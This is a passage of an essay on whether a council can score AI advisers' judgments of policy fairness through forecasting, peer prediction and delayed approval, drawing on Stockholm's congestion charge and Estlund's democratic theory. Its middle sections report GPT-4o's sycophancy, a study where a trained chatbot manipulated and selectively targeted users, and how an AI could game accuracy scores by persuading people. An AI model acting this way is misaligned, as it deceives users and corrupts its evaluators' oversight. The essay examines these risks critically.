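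Forecasting projects have also settled questions by the later opinion of one trusted person. Forecasters predict what this evaluator will conclude after careful research, and they score better the closer they come. Reciprocal scoring is similar, but the target is another group's forecast. The organisers of a small trial measured how much the forecasts reduced uncertainty, giving more weight to more important questions. For the same spending, forecasters from the organisers' own network achieved 72 per cent as much as the evaluator herself. Forecasters recruited from an online labour market made the estimates worse, because they tended to be less accurate than the evaluator's guess before she did any research.

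A panel could take the evaluator's place. The council could ask the AI for forecasts on a hundred measures, then draw five by lot for the panel to review. The AI wouldn't know which five, so it would have a reason to be honest about all of them. Residents would only have to accept the panel and its briefing, whereas a spot check by a teacher requires them to agree on an unbiased expert.

### Why a better-informed verdict might count for more

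A forecaster who correctly predicts the panel's verdict knows what the panel will think. The council needs some reason to give that verdict authority before it can treat the forecaster's knowledge as knowledge of what is fair, or even of what is good for the city.

One reason comes from philosophical accounts that tie a person's good to what he or she would want with full information. Peter Railton defended a well-known version in the 1980s. In his view, what is good for somebody is what a fully and vividly informed version of that person, reasoning without mistakes, would want him to want in his actual situation. His example is a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. The traveller's better-informed self would want him to drink clear fluids. If Railton is right, a resident who has lived with the charge for a year and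 studied its effects is closer to her fully informed self than she was before, so her later approval is better evidence of what is good for her.

The charge could still be unfair. Railton's account of a person's good concerns one person at a time, and he treated moral rightness separately, as what would be rational if everybody's interests counted equally. If 58 per cent of residents each gain a little from the charge and 42 per cent each lose a lot, a panel whose members vote on their own well-informed interests will approve of it. To find out whether the charge is fair, the council would have to ask panellists to judge it on everyone's behalf, and their extra information doesn't ensure that they will.

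Critics have also doubted that there is a definite fact about what a person would want with full information. J. David Velleman, discussing an earlier theory of this type by Richard Brandt, pointed out that the same facts can affect what we want differently depending on how they are presented. The council could show its panel a table of air-quality readings or a film of a child with asthma who lives on a main road. It could list the annual cost to low-paid drivers or let one of them speak. All four would be accurate, and there is no neutral way to present the facts that would show what informed residents really want.

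Connie Rosati argued in the 1990s that no single person could take in everything about the different lives open to her. To understand a life fully, she would have to see it as the person living it does, and each such experience would change how she saw the next. Even if someone managed it, she might have changed so much that her original self would have no reason to accept her verdict. Don Loeb raised similar doubts. Residents face a smaller version of this problem, since nobody can live through the same year both with and without the charge. Someone who sold her car in March has adapted by December, and her approval may reflect what she has got used to.

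These objections are strongest against using full information to define a person's good. A council that treats later approval only as evidence needs to assume only that residents tend to judge better once they know more. That is plausible where their first opinions rested on factual mistakes, for instance if they expected the charge to empty the shops and it didn't. If they disagreed because they gave different weights to a cleaner's costs and a family's clean air, more facts may change their opinions without bringing them closer to a right answer.

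### Methods tested on questions with answers

Finnveden set out more proposals in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024). They concern how to get trustworthy judgments from AI systems in areas that are hard to check, and forecasting is his main example:

- For forecasts about the next day's news, AI systems could write the questions, answer them and mark the answers in large numbers.
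- For forecasts of up to a year, there would be too few results for that kind of practice, but enough to find out which ways of reasoning work best and teach them to the models.
- For anything further off, there would be no results to train on, so people would have to rate the forecasts. To learn how to rate them well, researchers could use the shorter forecasts as a laboratory and test which arguments, and which kinds of conversation with an AI, lead people to accurate conclusions.

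He wants this laboratory to produce lessons that people can understand, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work. A very long prompt that happens to produce good results would be harder to trust on new questions. He also suggests a red team that tries to make the AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether people who rely on its advice notice.

None of these proposals uses delayed endorsement. The first two score forecasts against actual events. The third relies on human approval, but people would give it immediately, and its advantage over ordinary feedback would come from what they had learned about good arguments.

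Another of Finnveden's proposals, past-casting, could be turned into a test of delayed endorsement. It means training a model only on data from before some date and asking it to forecast what happened afterwards. A model that had seen nothing after 2015 could forecast how residents would feel about measures that cities introduced in 2016 and polled on a year later. Researchers could collect many results without waiting. The polls would rarely have involved two weekends of deliberation, so this would test forecasts of later opinion but not of considered opinion. Keeping out later information is also difficult. Forethought notes that some articles with an old date have since been updated, and that one forecasting project avoided the problem only by limiting its model to a few websites with reliable dates.

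The *Project ideas* list also covers areas with no ground truth, including much of philosophy. Finnveden hopes researchers can find methods that work on questions with known answers and apply them in these areas. For example, they could train an AI to manipulate people, see which arguments persuade people whether or not the conclusion is true, and train other systems to point out those arguments. An argument of that kind is suspicious on any subject, so a council could use one of these systems to check the panel's briefing. It would help less with an honest disagreement about whose costs matter more, because neither side needs a misleading argument.

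Finnveden is wary of treating the result of a deliberation as evidence that the deliberation was sound. He has views about which ways of thinking through an ethical question he would trust, but Forethought adds that somebody whose thinking had already gone wrong might not share them. A panel that had spent two weekends with a slanted briefing could approve of the charge, the AI's advice and the briefing, and the AI would get an excellent score for having predicted this.

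## Is later approval evidence that the advice was good?

Later approval seems to deserve more weight than a first reaction, because residents who have lived with a congestion charge for a year have seen some of its effects and had time to reflect.

Residents' later approval is weaker evidence the more often they would also come to approve of bad advice. Suppose the council thinks the AI's advice on a measure is as likely to be good as bad. If residents end up approving of 80 per cent of good measures and 40 per cent of bad ones, their approval raises the probability that the advice was good from 50 to 67 per cent. If they get used to almost anything, and approve of 80 per cent of good measures and 75 per cent of bad ones, the probability rises only to 52 per cent. If bad advice pleases them more than good advice, their approval lowers the probability. Nobody can measure these percentages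 for fairness without already knowing which measures are fair, but researchers have studied several things that would change them.

### Ratings given at once

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update made several changes, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting this behaviour.

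OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode shows that people can approve of answers that the developer itself rejects within days. It is weaker evidence that the same people would have changed their minds, because OpenAI reversed the update based on its own reading of early use and feedback, not on a second round of ratings.

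*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to comparing early and late ratings. The study covers more than 500,000 conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude that users had rated with a thumb up or down. The researchers used another Claude model to look for conversations in which the assistant could leave users with false beliefs, make their moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. They also used it to look for signs that this had already happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

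| What the AI might distort | Thumbs-up rate when the risk was present | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

The ratings come from different conversations, not from the same people rating the same advice twice. The low ratings are also partly a result of the method, because the classifier counted regret as a sign of harm and people who regret a conversation tend to rate it badly.

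The ratings for false beliefs are the most worrying for delayed endorsement. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, some people who had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by the AI soon came back to say that it hadn't sounded like them, after the reply showed them the mistake. Most of those whom the AI had confirmed in a conspiracy theory went on believing it, because nothing similar had corrected them. Similarly, a resident told by the AI that the charge prevents a hundred deaths a year has no way of noticing if the figure is wrong, and may still approve of the charge for that reason ten years later.

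Just asking raters to think about the long run can also change which reply they choose. In a second study by Kumar and colleagues, a language model polished replies to people seeking advice. Polished human replies came first when raters chose the best reply overall, but polished GPT-4o replies came first when they chose the reply most beneficial in the long run.

### What happened in Stockholm

Stockholm's congestion charge has gone through most of the stages that the council would need to observe. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes its history and analyses six surveys. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor promised that there would be no road tolls. The party then needed the Greens' support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial in return. Opponents called for a referendum, which they expected to win, but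 it was held only after the trial.

The trial ran from January to July 2006. Drivers paid between €1 and €2 each time they crossed a line around the inner city, up to €6 a day. Traffic across the line fell by 22 per cent, and congestion by between 30 and 50 per cent. In the September referendum, 53 per cent of valid votes in the city were for keeping the charge, and it returned permanently in 2007. Several neighbouring municipalities held their own votes, and counting all of them gives a majority against. However, the only neighbours that held one had centre-right majorities and hostile opinion polls.

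The surveys asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge.

| Survey | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charge returned | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
| 2011 | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

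An AI that had recommended the charge in 2005 and forecast 65 per cent approval would have seemed badly wrong at first and exactly right two years later. But its success would have depended on whether the council counted undecided people. In 2007, 65 per cent of people with an opinion were in favour, but only 52 per cent were when undecided people were included.

The undecided also account for much of the later rise. Between April 2006 and December 2007, the "yes" share grew by 4 points, the "no" share fell by 15 and the "don't know" share grew by 11. The surveys questioned different people each time, so we can't tell how individuals' answers changed. The 2007 survey also covered only the city, while the earlier ones covered the county, where support was consistently about 3 points lower.

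Voters approved the charge but did not reward the politicians behind it. According to Access Magazine, the parties that opposed the tolls clearly won the general election held at the same time as the referendum. A council therefore can't score advice by the political success of whoever gave it.

### Learning or getting used to it

Most commentators thought people had changed their minds because they saw the charge working. Eliasson found that, at any one time, people who believed the charge had cut congestion were much more likely to support it. But these beliefs changed far less than support did. Belief in the charge's benefits rose a little in 2006, stayed level in 2007 while support jumped, and by 2010 had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, while support was as high as ever. Support also rose whatever people believed. It went from a low of 63 per cent to 90 per cent among those who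 saw large benefits, and more than tripled among those who saw no effect.

That last finding is less decisive than it looks. More people said "no effect" in 2011 than in any earlier survey, and some of them may have been supporters who noticed the emptier streets in 2006 but later forgot what the streets had been like before. Their approval would rest on a good reason they no longer remembered. But forgetting can't explain the jump in 2007, when beliefs about the benefits had not yet faded.

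Self-interest doesn't explain the change either. Support among drivers who often paid the charge rose from 15 to 53 per cent, and it rose among people without a car too. People also learned that some of their fears were groundless, since the overcrowding on public transport, jams on the ring roads and technical failures they had expected did not happen. The council would want to reward an AI that had foreseen this, but Eliasson thinks such learning explains only part of the rise in support.

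Other explanations for later approval have little to do with whether the charge was a good idea. People may resist change in any direction, or feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose crossing the line costs a driver €2 and saves her five minutes, which are worth €1.50 to her as a gain but €2.50 as a loss. She opposes the charge before it begins and its abolition afterwards, although she has learned nothing in between.

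Eliasson also suggests that people had no settled view of something as unfamiliar as paying for road space, so they judged it by their views on a more familiar subject. Those who thought of the charge as a tax disliked it, and those who thought of it as an environmental measure liked it. Once the trial began, the share of positive newspaper articles rose from 3 to 42 per cent, and the share of negative ones fell from 39 to 22. Eliasson says that no single explanation is conclusive and calls some of his own speculative.

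The surveys also weaken the assumption that later judges know the consequences. The changes drivers reported added up to 5 to 10 per cent fewer trips across the line, but private trips had fallen by about 30 per cent. People also forgot their old opinions. In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents were supporters who said they had become more positive that year. When the 2007 survey asked about the same year, only 13 per cent said they had, although support had risen by 19 points. The council would have to record opinions before a measure begins, because residents can't reliably report afterwards how their opinions have changed.

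A comparison group would rule out some explanations. *Determinants of congestion pricing acceptability* compared Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, which had no charge. Opinion in Stockholm was similar to that in the other two cities before the charge, and became much more favourable only afterwards. This makes it unlikely that congestion charges were becoming popular everywhere. The council could use control panels in other cities in the same way, and subtract any change that happens without the measure. But the comparison shows only that experience changed opinion, not whether people learned something from it or got used to the charge.

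Stockholm may also be an unusually successful case. *Explaining public acceptance of congestion charging*, a study of Bergen in Norway, warns that research has concentrated on successes such as Stockholm and London and has often overlooked how much support varies from place to place. If opposition usually softens after a charge begins, a forecaster who added 20 points to the support in every early poll would predict later approval well without having any view about fairness.

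### An AI that talks to its judges

Residents may get used to a measure without any help from the AI that recommended it, but an AI that talks to them can also change their verdict directly.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration of how training can produce advice that wins later approval without being good. They trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user wondered whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, then made a choice and rated the chatbot. The simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks and nudge users towards the harmful choice. Collecting ratings after the consequences did not prevent this, because the chatbot had influenced which consequences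 the users experienced.

In another setting, only 2 per cent of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and behaved properly with nearly everybody else, so a spot check on typical users would have found little wrong. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using a second model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but they sometimes made the manipulation subtler or the model look safer than it was. The model was weak by today's standards, the users were simulated, and the researchers call the smoking scenario unrealistic. The experiments are evidence of what such a reward encourages, but little evidence of how often current systems manipulate people.

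Current models can persuade people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people how far they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 15 minutes, and rated the proposal again. AI systems changed people's ratings more than ordinary participants, professional canvassers and elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for them, and could win prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI systems still moved people's ratings 4.6 points further.

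Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 of the participants between five and ten months later. The effect of an AI conversation had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of a human one from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. This favors delayed endorsement, since the delay removes most of the effect of a single conversation. But they point out that the effect in real life may depend on how often people talk to an AI. A chatbot that residents use every week can repeat its arguments, including just before the poll.

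Persuasion of this kind doesn't depend much on truth. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed largely unable to spot false claims. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied.

Approval is worth more as evidence if residents have weighed the AI's reasons for themselves. If they have simply taken its word, the council is hearing the AI's own opinion again. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this on everyday dilemmas in which people must choose between their own interest and somebody else's:

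- In the first study, people read the same kind of advice under the name of a human philosopher or of a language model. They trusted the human more, but both persuaded them equally.
- In the second, people first saw a language model give good or poor advice on other matters. Its record made no difference to how far it persuaded them.
- In the third, the model supported its recommendation with good reasons, with no reasons or with absurd ones. Good reasons persuaded people no more than no reasons did, although absurd ones may have put them off.

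Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each answer if it seems good enough. Finding no difference is weaker evidence than finding one, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that making more claims does persuade people. Both results may hold, since Landes and colleagues studied brief advice on small personal choices and Hackenburg and colleagues studied long arguments about policy. Neither gives much reason to think that people who agree with an AI have checked its argument. A resident who accepts the AI's view in January that the charge is fair, and still holds it a year later, may never have judged the question independently.

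### Making people predictable

Even if the council scored only the accuracy of the AI's forecasts, the AI would still have a motive to persuade people. Suppose the AI states the probability that each resident will approve of the charge after a year, and the council scores it by squared error. If 55 per cent will approve and the AI says 0.55 for everybody, its expected error per resident is 0.55 × 0.45² + 0.45 × 0.55², or about 0.25. If it first persuades people until 90 per cent will approve, and then says 0.90, the error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9², or 0.09. The AI was honest and had the right percentage both times, so its score improved only because residents became easier to predict.

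The AI would get the same 0.09 if it turned people against the charge until only 10 per cent approved. Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. Under the logarithmic rule, the expected score improves from −0.69 to −0.33. With any strictly proper rule, a graph of an honest forecaster's expected score against the true probability curves upwards, so the score is highest at one of the ends, where the outcome is certain.

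Scoring a single forecast of the overall share reduces the problem. On a panel of 200, the expected squared error from chance alone falls only from about 0.0012 to 0.0005 when approval moves from 55 to 90 per cent. But the AI will usually be unsure of the share. If it thinks 45 and 65 per cent are equally likely, this uncertainty adds 0.01 to the expected squared error of its best forecast, 55 per cent. It can remove that error by campaigning until one of the two shares is certain.

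Comparing the AI with an independent forecaster creates a different problem. Suppose the forecaster predicts a 0.55 chance of approval for every resident, and the AI then raises approval to 90 per cent by persuasion. The forecaster's error per resident is 0.21 and the AI's is 0.09, so the AI appears to have seen something the forecaster missed. The council could ask the forecaster to report after the persuasion instead. Both would then say 0.90, and the AI would gain nothing. But an AI that had honestly foreseen a change of opinion a year in advance would gain nothing either.

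### Keeping the verdict independent

The most direct protection is to ask people who have had no contact with the AI. Such people will be hard to find if residents use the same system for other purposes, and the AI's claims can also reach them through neighbours or the newspaper. The council could recruit assessors from another city, but they would not have lived with the charge, and that experience was the main reason for trusting a later verdict.

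Asking residents on several dates helps to separate persuasion from habit. The influence of one conversation had mostly faded within ten months, whereas support in Stockholm grew for nearly two years after the trial began and then stayed high. Persuasion is therefore more likely to affect early answers, and habit later ones. If approval is high in the first month and low after a year, the council should suspect persuasion. If approval rises slowly while beliefs about the charge's effects stay the same, habit is the likelier cause, although residents may also be slowly learning things that a survey question about congestion doesn't measure.

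The council should also poll its deliberative panel again. Two weekends of discussion may have a more lasting effect than fifteen minutes with a chatbot, but some of that effect could still fade after panellists go home. Suppose 58 per cent approve on the final Sunday and 51 per cent six months later. The lower figure might mean that the panel had got carried away, or that its members had forgotten what the experts told them. A second poll can measure the drop but can't show which opinion was better considered.

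As another safeguard, one AI could argue for the charge and another against it, so that residents hear both sides. Human opponents would struggle against an unrestricted AI. Hackenburg and colleagues coached 43 of their debaters with a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them, and the debaters still lost by 4.1 points. The gap closed only when the AI had to write roughly as slowly and briefly as the debaters did. The council could impose the same limits whenever a resident argues against the AI.

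A debate between evenly matched sides could still be inaccurate, because people recognised false claims so poorly. Hackenburg and colleagues add that whoever builds persuasive systems can decide which positions those systems will argue for. Two models with similar training may also leave out the same point, for instance that the charge burdens cleaners on early shifts, and residents would then hear a lively debate that never mentioned it.

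### The measure nobody tried

Even panellists whom no AI has influenced have lived with only one of the possible policies. Suppose that before either exists, 40 per cent of residents support the charge and 55 per cent support new bus lanes, and that living with either one would raise its support by 20 points. The AI recommends the charge, the council introduces it, and a year later 60 per cent approve. The advice looks right, although 75 per cent would have approved of the bus lanes. If familiarity adds 20 points to support for any measure, every measure that starts above 30 per cent ends up with a majority.

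Advice against change can vindicate itself in the same way. *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, contrasts the Stockholm vote with one in Edinburgh, where a clear majority rejected a proposed charge before anybody had experienced it. Somebody who had recommended the charge in Stockholm and somebody who had advised against it in Edinburgh could both claim that the public agreed with them, though nobody knows how Edinburgh would have voted after a trial.

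Stockholm's residents saw part of the alternative. According to the trade magazine TransportXtra, Eliasson recalled that traffic "almost rebounded" to its old level when the trial ended, before the referendum. Within a year, people had driven without the charge, with it and then without it again. The council could run the same kind of trial for any measure it can switch off, but not for a new tram line. A seven-month trial is also too short to show what a charge does to rents or to where people choose to work, and residents would still be comparing the charge with no charge rather than with the bus lanes.

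To test the bus lanes as well, the council would need a similar city that introduced them in the same year. After a year, residents of both cities could say which measure they preferred. If each group preferred its own, habit would be the likely reason. If both preferred the charge, habit couldn't be the whole explanation, because the people with bus lanes would never have got used to a charge. This would be much stronger evidence than one city's approval, but each group would know the other's measure only by hearsay, and the cities would differ in other ways.

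## Could any of these scores certify that an AI judges politics better than citizens?

Suppose the council has spent five years scoring an AI system with the truth serum, peer prediction and delayed endorsement, and the AI has outscored the average resident every time. The council now wants to tell residents that the AI is a better judge than they are of whether local measures are fair. Certifying this takes more than a high score:

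- The score has to track better judgment. A higher score must mean that the AI is better at telling fair measures from unfair ones, and not only better at agreeing with people.
- Laypeople have to be able to see that it does, without relying entirely on a specialist's word.
- People with different reasonable values have to be able to accept it. A resident who worries most about the cleaner's costs and one who worries most about clean air should both regard the score as a fair test.

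Surgeons are easier to certify. Patients recover or they don't, anybody can understand the record, and nearly everybody wants to recover, whatever their politics.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses a definition under which an adviser is an epistemic authority for someone who correctly believes that the adviser has superior knowledge in some domain. Under this definition, an AI that judges fairness better than citizens is not an authority if nobody can tell that it does, and neither is an AI that people trust by mistake.

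### Why knowing better doesn't give a right to rule

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, explains why it matters whether people with different values can accept the claim. He grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others which ones are, but he argues that this knowledge doesn't entitle them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government.

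Estlund's clearest example is religious. Suppose the pope really does know God's will. If knowledge gave a right to rule, Catholics could use their doctrine to justify coercing atheists, who mistakenly doubt that the pope has this knowledge. Estlund thinks the doctrine can't justify this, because a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others, so a racist's objection carries no weight. But a view can be mistaken and still qualify. He doesn't give a complete test for which views qualify.

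A resident might accept that the AI has an excellent score but deny that agreement with a panel shows anything about fairness. Because she is neither crazy nor vicious, on Estlund's account her objection would block the AI's claim to rule, even if the AI is the better judge.

Democracy has to meet the same standard, but its defenders need to show much less. If only fairness between voters mattered, the council could settle everything by tossing a coin, which gives everyone an equal chance. Estlund concludes that people also expect voting to do somewhat better than a coin. He compares it with a jury trial, whose verdict binds the jailer even when it is wrong, partly because everybody can see that trials tend to reach the right verdict. *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2009) adds that all qualified points of view can agree that democratic arrangements have some tendency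 to produce good decisions. An AI that claimed the right to rule would need similar agreement that it does better than the citizens, which is much harder to get than agreement that citizens do better than chance.

John Stuart Mill proposed extra votes for educated people, and he thought those with fewer votes had to be able to understand the grounds. Estlund, who uses this proposal as a test case in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, accepts that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely, but denies that everybody must therefore accept extra votes for its educated members. Educated people might also be more racist than the rest, for instance, which could cancel out the benefit. Residents could raise the same objection to an AI that has read every transport study. People who write about transport policy may rarely start work at five in the morning, and a system that learned from their writing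 may share their blind spots.

Not everybody accepts Estlund's standard. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* argues that citizens have a right to competent rule, which universal suffrage violates. It concedes that giving more power to competent people seems to fail the test of qualified acceptability, but holds that this is still less unjust than letting everybody vote. Someone who agrees could drop the requirement that people with different values accept the score, but would still need evidence that the AI is a more competent judge than citizens.

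Some objections to rule by experts don't rely on Estlund's standard. *Authority and Expertise* argues that experts could have authority only as a remedy for other people's unreliability, and only if a policy of obeying them doesn't run into very similar problems. An AI may fail the second condition, because residents who are too unreliable to judge whether a charge is fair may also be too unreliable to judge which AI is good at judging fairness. *Estlund on Epistocracy* suggests that the available options may depend on who does the choosing. Drivers might pay a charge that they voted for but boycott the same charge if an AI imposed it, so the city could end up worse off even if the AI chose perfectly.

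### Three scores against three requirements

| | Does the score track better judgment of fairness? | Can laypeople see that it does? | Can people with different values accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth serum | Only if opinion leans towards "fair" when a measure is fair | No, they have to trust a theorem | No, unless they share a prior |
| Peer prediction | Only if the other respondents' answers do | The simpler versions are easy to follow, but not the language-model version | No, the result depends on the peers |
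| Delayed endorsement | Only if approval improves with time and information | They can see that a forecast came true, but not that the approval was wise | They may accept the poll, but not that it settles what is fair |

None of these scores clearly tracks better judgment, because they all compare the AI with people. The truth serum also scores people as highly when they all swap the labels as when they all answer honestly. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that a large class of mechanisms designed without knowledge of the prior can't score honesty strictly higher than such a swap. A city where everyone called fair measures unfair and unfair measures fair would therefore score at least as well as one that got every answer right. A mechanism designed with the prior can score honesty higher, but the prior only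 describes how common each opinion is.

Laypeople would find delayed endorsement the easiest to check. If the AI predicted that 65 per cent would approve and the panel reported 58, a newspaper could print both numbers. The many-question score is also fairly simple, since it gives points for agreeing with people more often than chance would predict. But when a language model does the predicting, a resident would have to trust the probabilities that a small model gave to hundreds of words. The resident would also have to trust the choice of that model, which made a large difference in the experiments. The truth serum's participants mostly had to take it on trust too.

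A more capable AI would be harder for citizens to check. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume the rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds. Residents can follow a mayor's reasoning and spot a bad excuse. The further an AI is ahead of them, the less they can judge its reasons directly and the more they have to rely on its score.

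### Two panels, two winners

All these mechanisms compare an adviser with some group of people or models, so somebody has to choose the group. The choice matters little if people differ only in what they know, as a common prior implies, but much more if they differ in their values.

Suppose the city has two districts, Harbour and Hill. Some residents judge fairness by means, so that people who can afford more pay more, and others by use, so that everybody pays the same for the same use. In Harbour, 80 per cent judge by means and 20 per cent by use, and in Hill the shares are reversed. Two AI advisers judge a long list of local measures. Adviser M always judges by means and adviser U always by use, and neither makes mistakes about the facts or its own standard. Under each standard, half of the measures are fair, and the advisers give the same verdict on half of the list.

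On a Harbour panel, M always agrees with the 80 per cent who share its standard and agrees with the others half the time, so its agreement is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90 per cent. U agrees with the 80 per cent half the time and always agrees with the others, so its agreement is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1, or 60 per cent. Answers on unrelated measures match half the time, so the many-question score subtracts 0.5 from each figure.

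| | Harbour panel | Hill panel |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with adviser M | 90% | 60% |
| Agreement with adviser U | 60% | 90% |
| Many-question score of M | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Many-question score of U | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The two panels rank the same advisers in opposite orders, although everybody is honest and nobody is misinformed. Delayed endorsement doesn't change this. After a year, on average 90 per cent of Harbour residents would approve of M's verdicts and 60 per cent of U's. The residents have no reason to change their minds, because they weren't mistaken about anything.

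If the panel is drawn from the whole city, the winner depends on who turns up. If 60 per cent of the population lives in Harbour, a representative panel gives M a score of 0.28 and U a score of 0.22. If Hill residents are twice as likely to accept the invitation, they make up 57 per cent of the panel, and U wins by 0.27 to 0.23. The council can correct for turnout by weighting the answers. The score would then show that more people in the city judge by means, which a simple poll could have shown. People who judge by use would still have no reason to think M the better judge.

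Comparing an AI with citizens runs into the same problem. Qiu and colleagues' scores only rank participants within a pool, so the council would have to put citizens in the pool with the AI systems. Suppose that knowing one AI's answer improves the prediction of another AI's by 0.5 points, because the two learned from similar text. The improvement is 0.2 points between two citizens and 0.1 between an AI and a citizen. In a pool of eight AI systems and two citizens, each AI averages (7 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.1)/9, or 0.41, and each citizen 0.11. In a pool of two AI systems and eight citizens, each AI averages 0.14 and each citizen 0.18. The council could make either group look like the better judges by changing the mix of AI systems and citizens. Qiu and colleagues' guarantee for participants with different priors doesn't settle this, because it concerns whether participants gain by lying, not which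 population the council should draw from.

Differences in values can also remove the incentive to be honest, because a supporter of the charge in Hill and a supporter in Harbour may expect very different answers from other people. Suppose a Hill supporter is sure that 30 per cent of the city thinks the charge fair, and believes everyone else expects 50 per cent. Under the truth serum she expects to score ln(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, for saying "fair" and ln(0.7/0.5), or +0.34, for saying "unfair", so she does better by lying. If everyone shared a common prior, she couldn't expect to gain by lying.

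People may also give the same answer for different reasons. One resident calls the charge unfair because it takes a larger share of a cleaner's wage, and another because drivers already pay for the roads through their taxes. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* notes that Prelec named this as a condition under which the gap between honest and deceptive answers shrinks towards zero.

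Some mechanisms ask only for an answer, not a prediction, and adjust their payments as answers come in. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proves that if people can start with any beliefs and revise them in different ways, no such mechanism is guaranteed to end up with an accurate picture of how opinion is distributed. So a mechanism of this kind may not even measure the city's opinion correctly, which it would have to do before anyone could ask whether that opinion is right.

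The council could still certify that one adviser is better than another when it scores higher in every community with a reasonable view, and both districts could accept that. Suppose a careless copy of adviser M misapplies M's standard on a fifth of the measures. It agrees with 74 per cent of answers in Harbour and 56 per cent in Hill, compared with 90 and 60 per cent for M, so both panels prefer M. This rule would exclude careless advisers, but it wouldn't decide between M and U.

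### Trusting the score because it works on traffic

The council could try anchoring, which means validating a score on questions with checkable answers before trusting it on questions without them. It might ask ten AI systems about traffic, revenue and bus delays for sixty past measures, then check whether the systems with the highest peer-prediction scores also gave the most accurate answers. If they did, the council would use the same score to rank the systems on questions of fairness.

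Anchoring is attractive because many disagreements about fairness begin as disagreements about facts. Suppose a resident calls the charge fair if the health benefits to families on the main roads outweigh the costs to low-paid drivers, and she counts every euro those drivers lose as w euros. The benefits are worth €1.5 million a year and the costs are €0.8 million, so she should call the charge fair if 1.5 is greater than 0.8w, or w is below about 1.9. If her w is 1 but she wrongly believes the benefits are only €0.5 million, she will call it unfair. An adviser with a proven record on health and revenue can correct her, and her verdict on fairness will improve by her own standard.

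Laypeople can also see an AI's record on checkable questions. Forethought recommends building a long record of whether AI systems get important real-world questions right. It also suggests that institutions with different political affiliations check the claims of a central project, or train their own truth-seeking systems and see whether those systems converge. If the drivers' association and the cycling campaign each trained a system and both systems predicted the same fall in traffic, residents on both sides would have a reason to believe the prediction.

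But another resident with w = 3 will call the charge unfair whichever figure she believes, since her weighted costs are €2.4 million. No traffic count can show whether w should be 1 or 3. An adviser's record covers the €1.5 million and the €0.8 million, but the remaining disagreement is about w.

Anchoring a score also assumes that it works for the same reason on questions with answers and on value questions. Honest and careful people agree about traffic because they all observe the same streets, but they may agree about fairness because they live in the same district. Qiu and colleagues' scores hardly tracked accuracy even on humanities questions that had answers.

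Some critics of democracy propose giving votes only to citizens who pass a test of political knowledge. Ingham and Wiens reply in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that even if knowledge makes any given person a better voter, people who have it may not be better voters on average than people who lack it. They compare this with statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because doctors prescribe them to people who were already at risk.

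The same could happen with AI systems. Suppose half of the candidates learned mainly from engineering and economics, and they get 85 per cent of traffic questions right while the other half get 70 per cent. Suppose also that, if somebody could mark answers about fairness, the engineering group would get 60 per cent right, because it overlooks burdens that nobody counts, and the others 68 per cent. Within each group, the better forecasters might still be slightly better judges of fairness, as anchoring assumes. But if the council picked the best forecasters overall, it would choose the engineering group and get worse judgments, and it would never find out, because nobody can mark the answers about fairness. Without a direct measure of who votes correctly, Ingham and Wiens see no reason to expect the typical voter who passes the test to do better than the typical citizen, but they don't claim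 that the typical citizen does better either.

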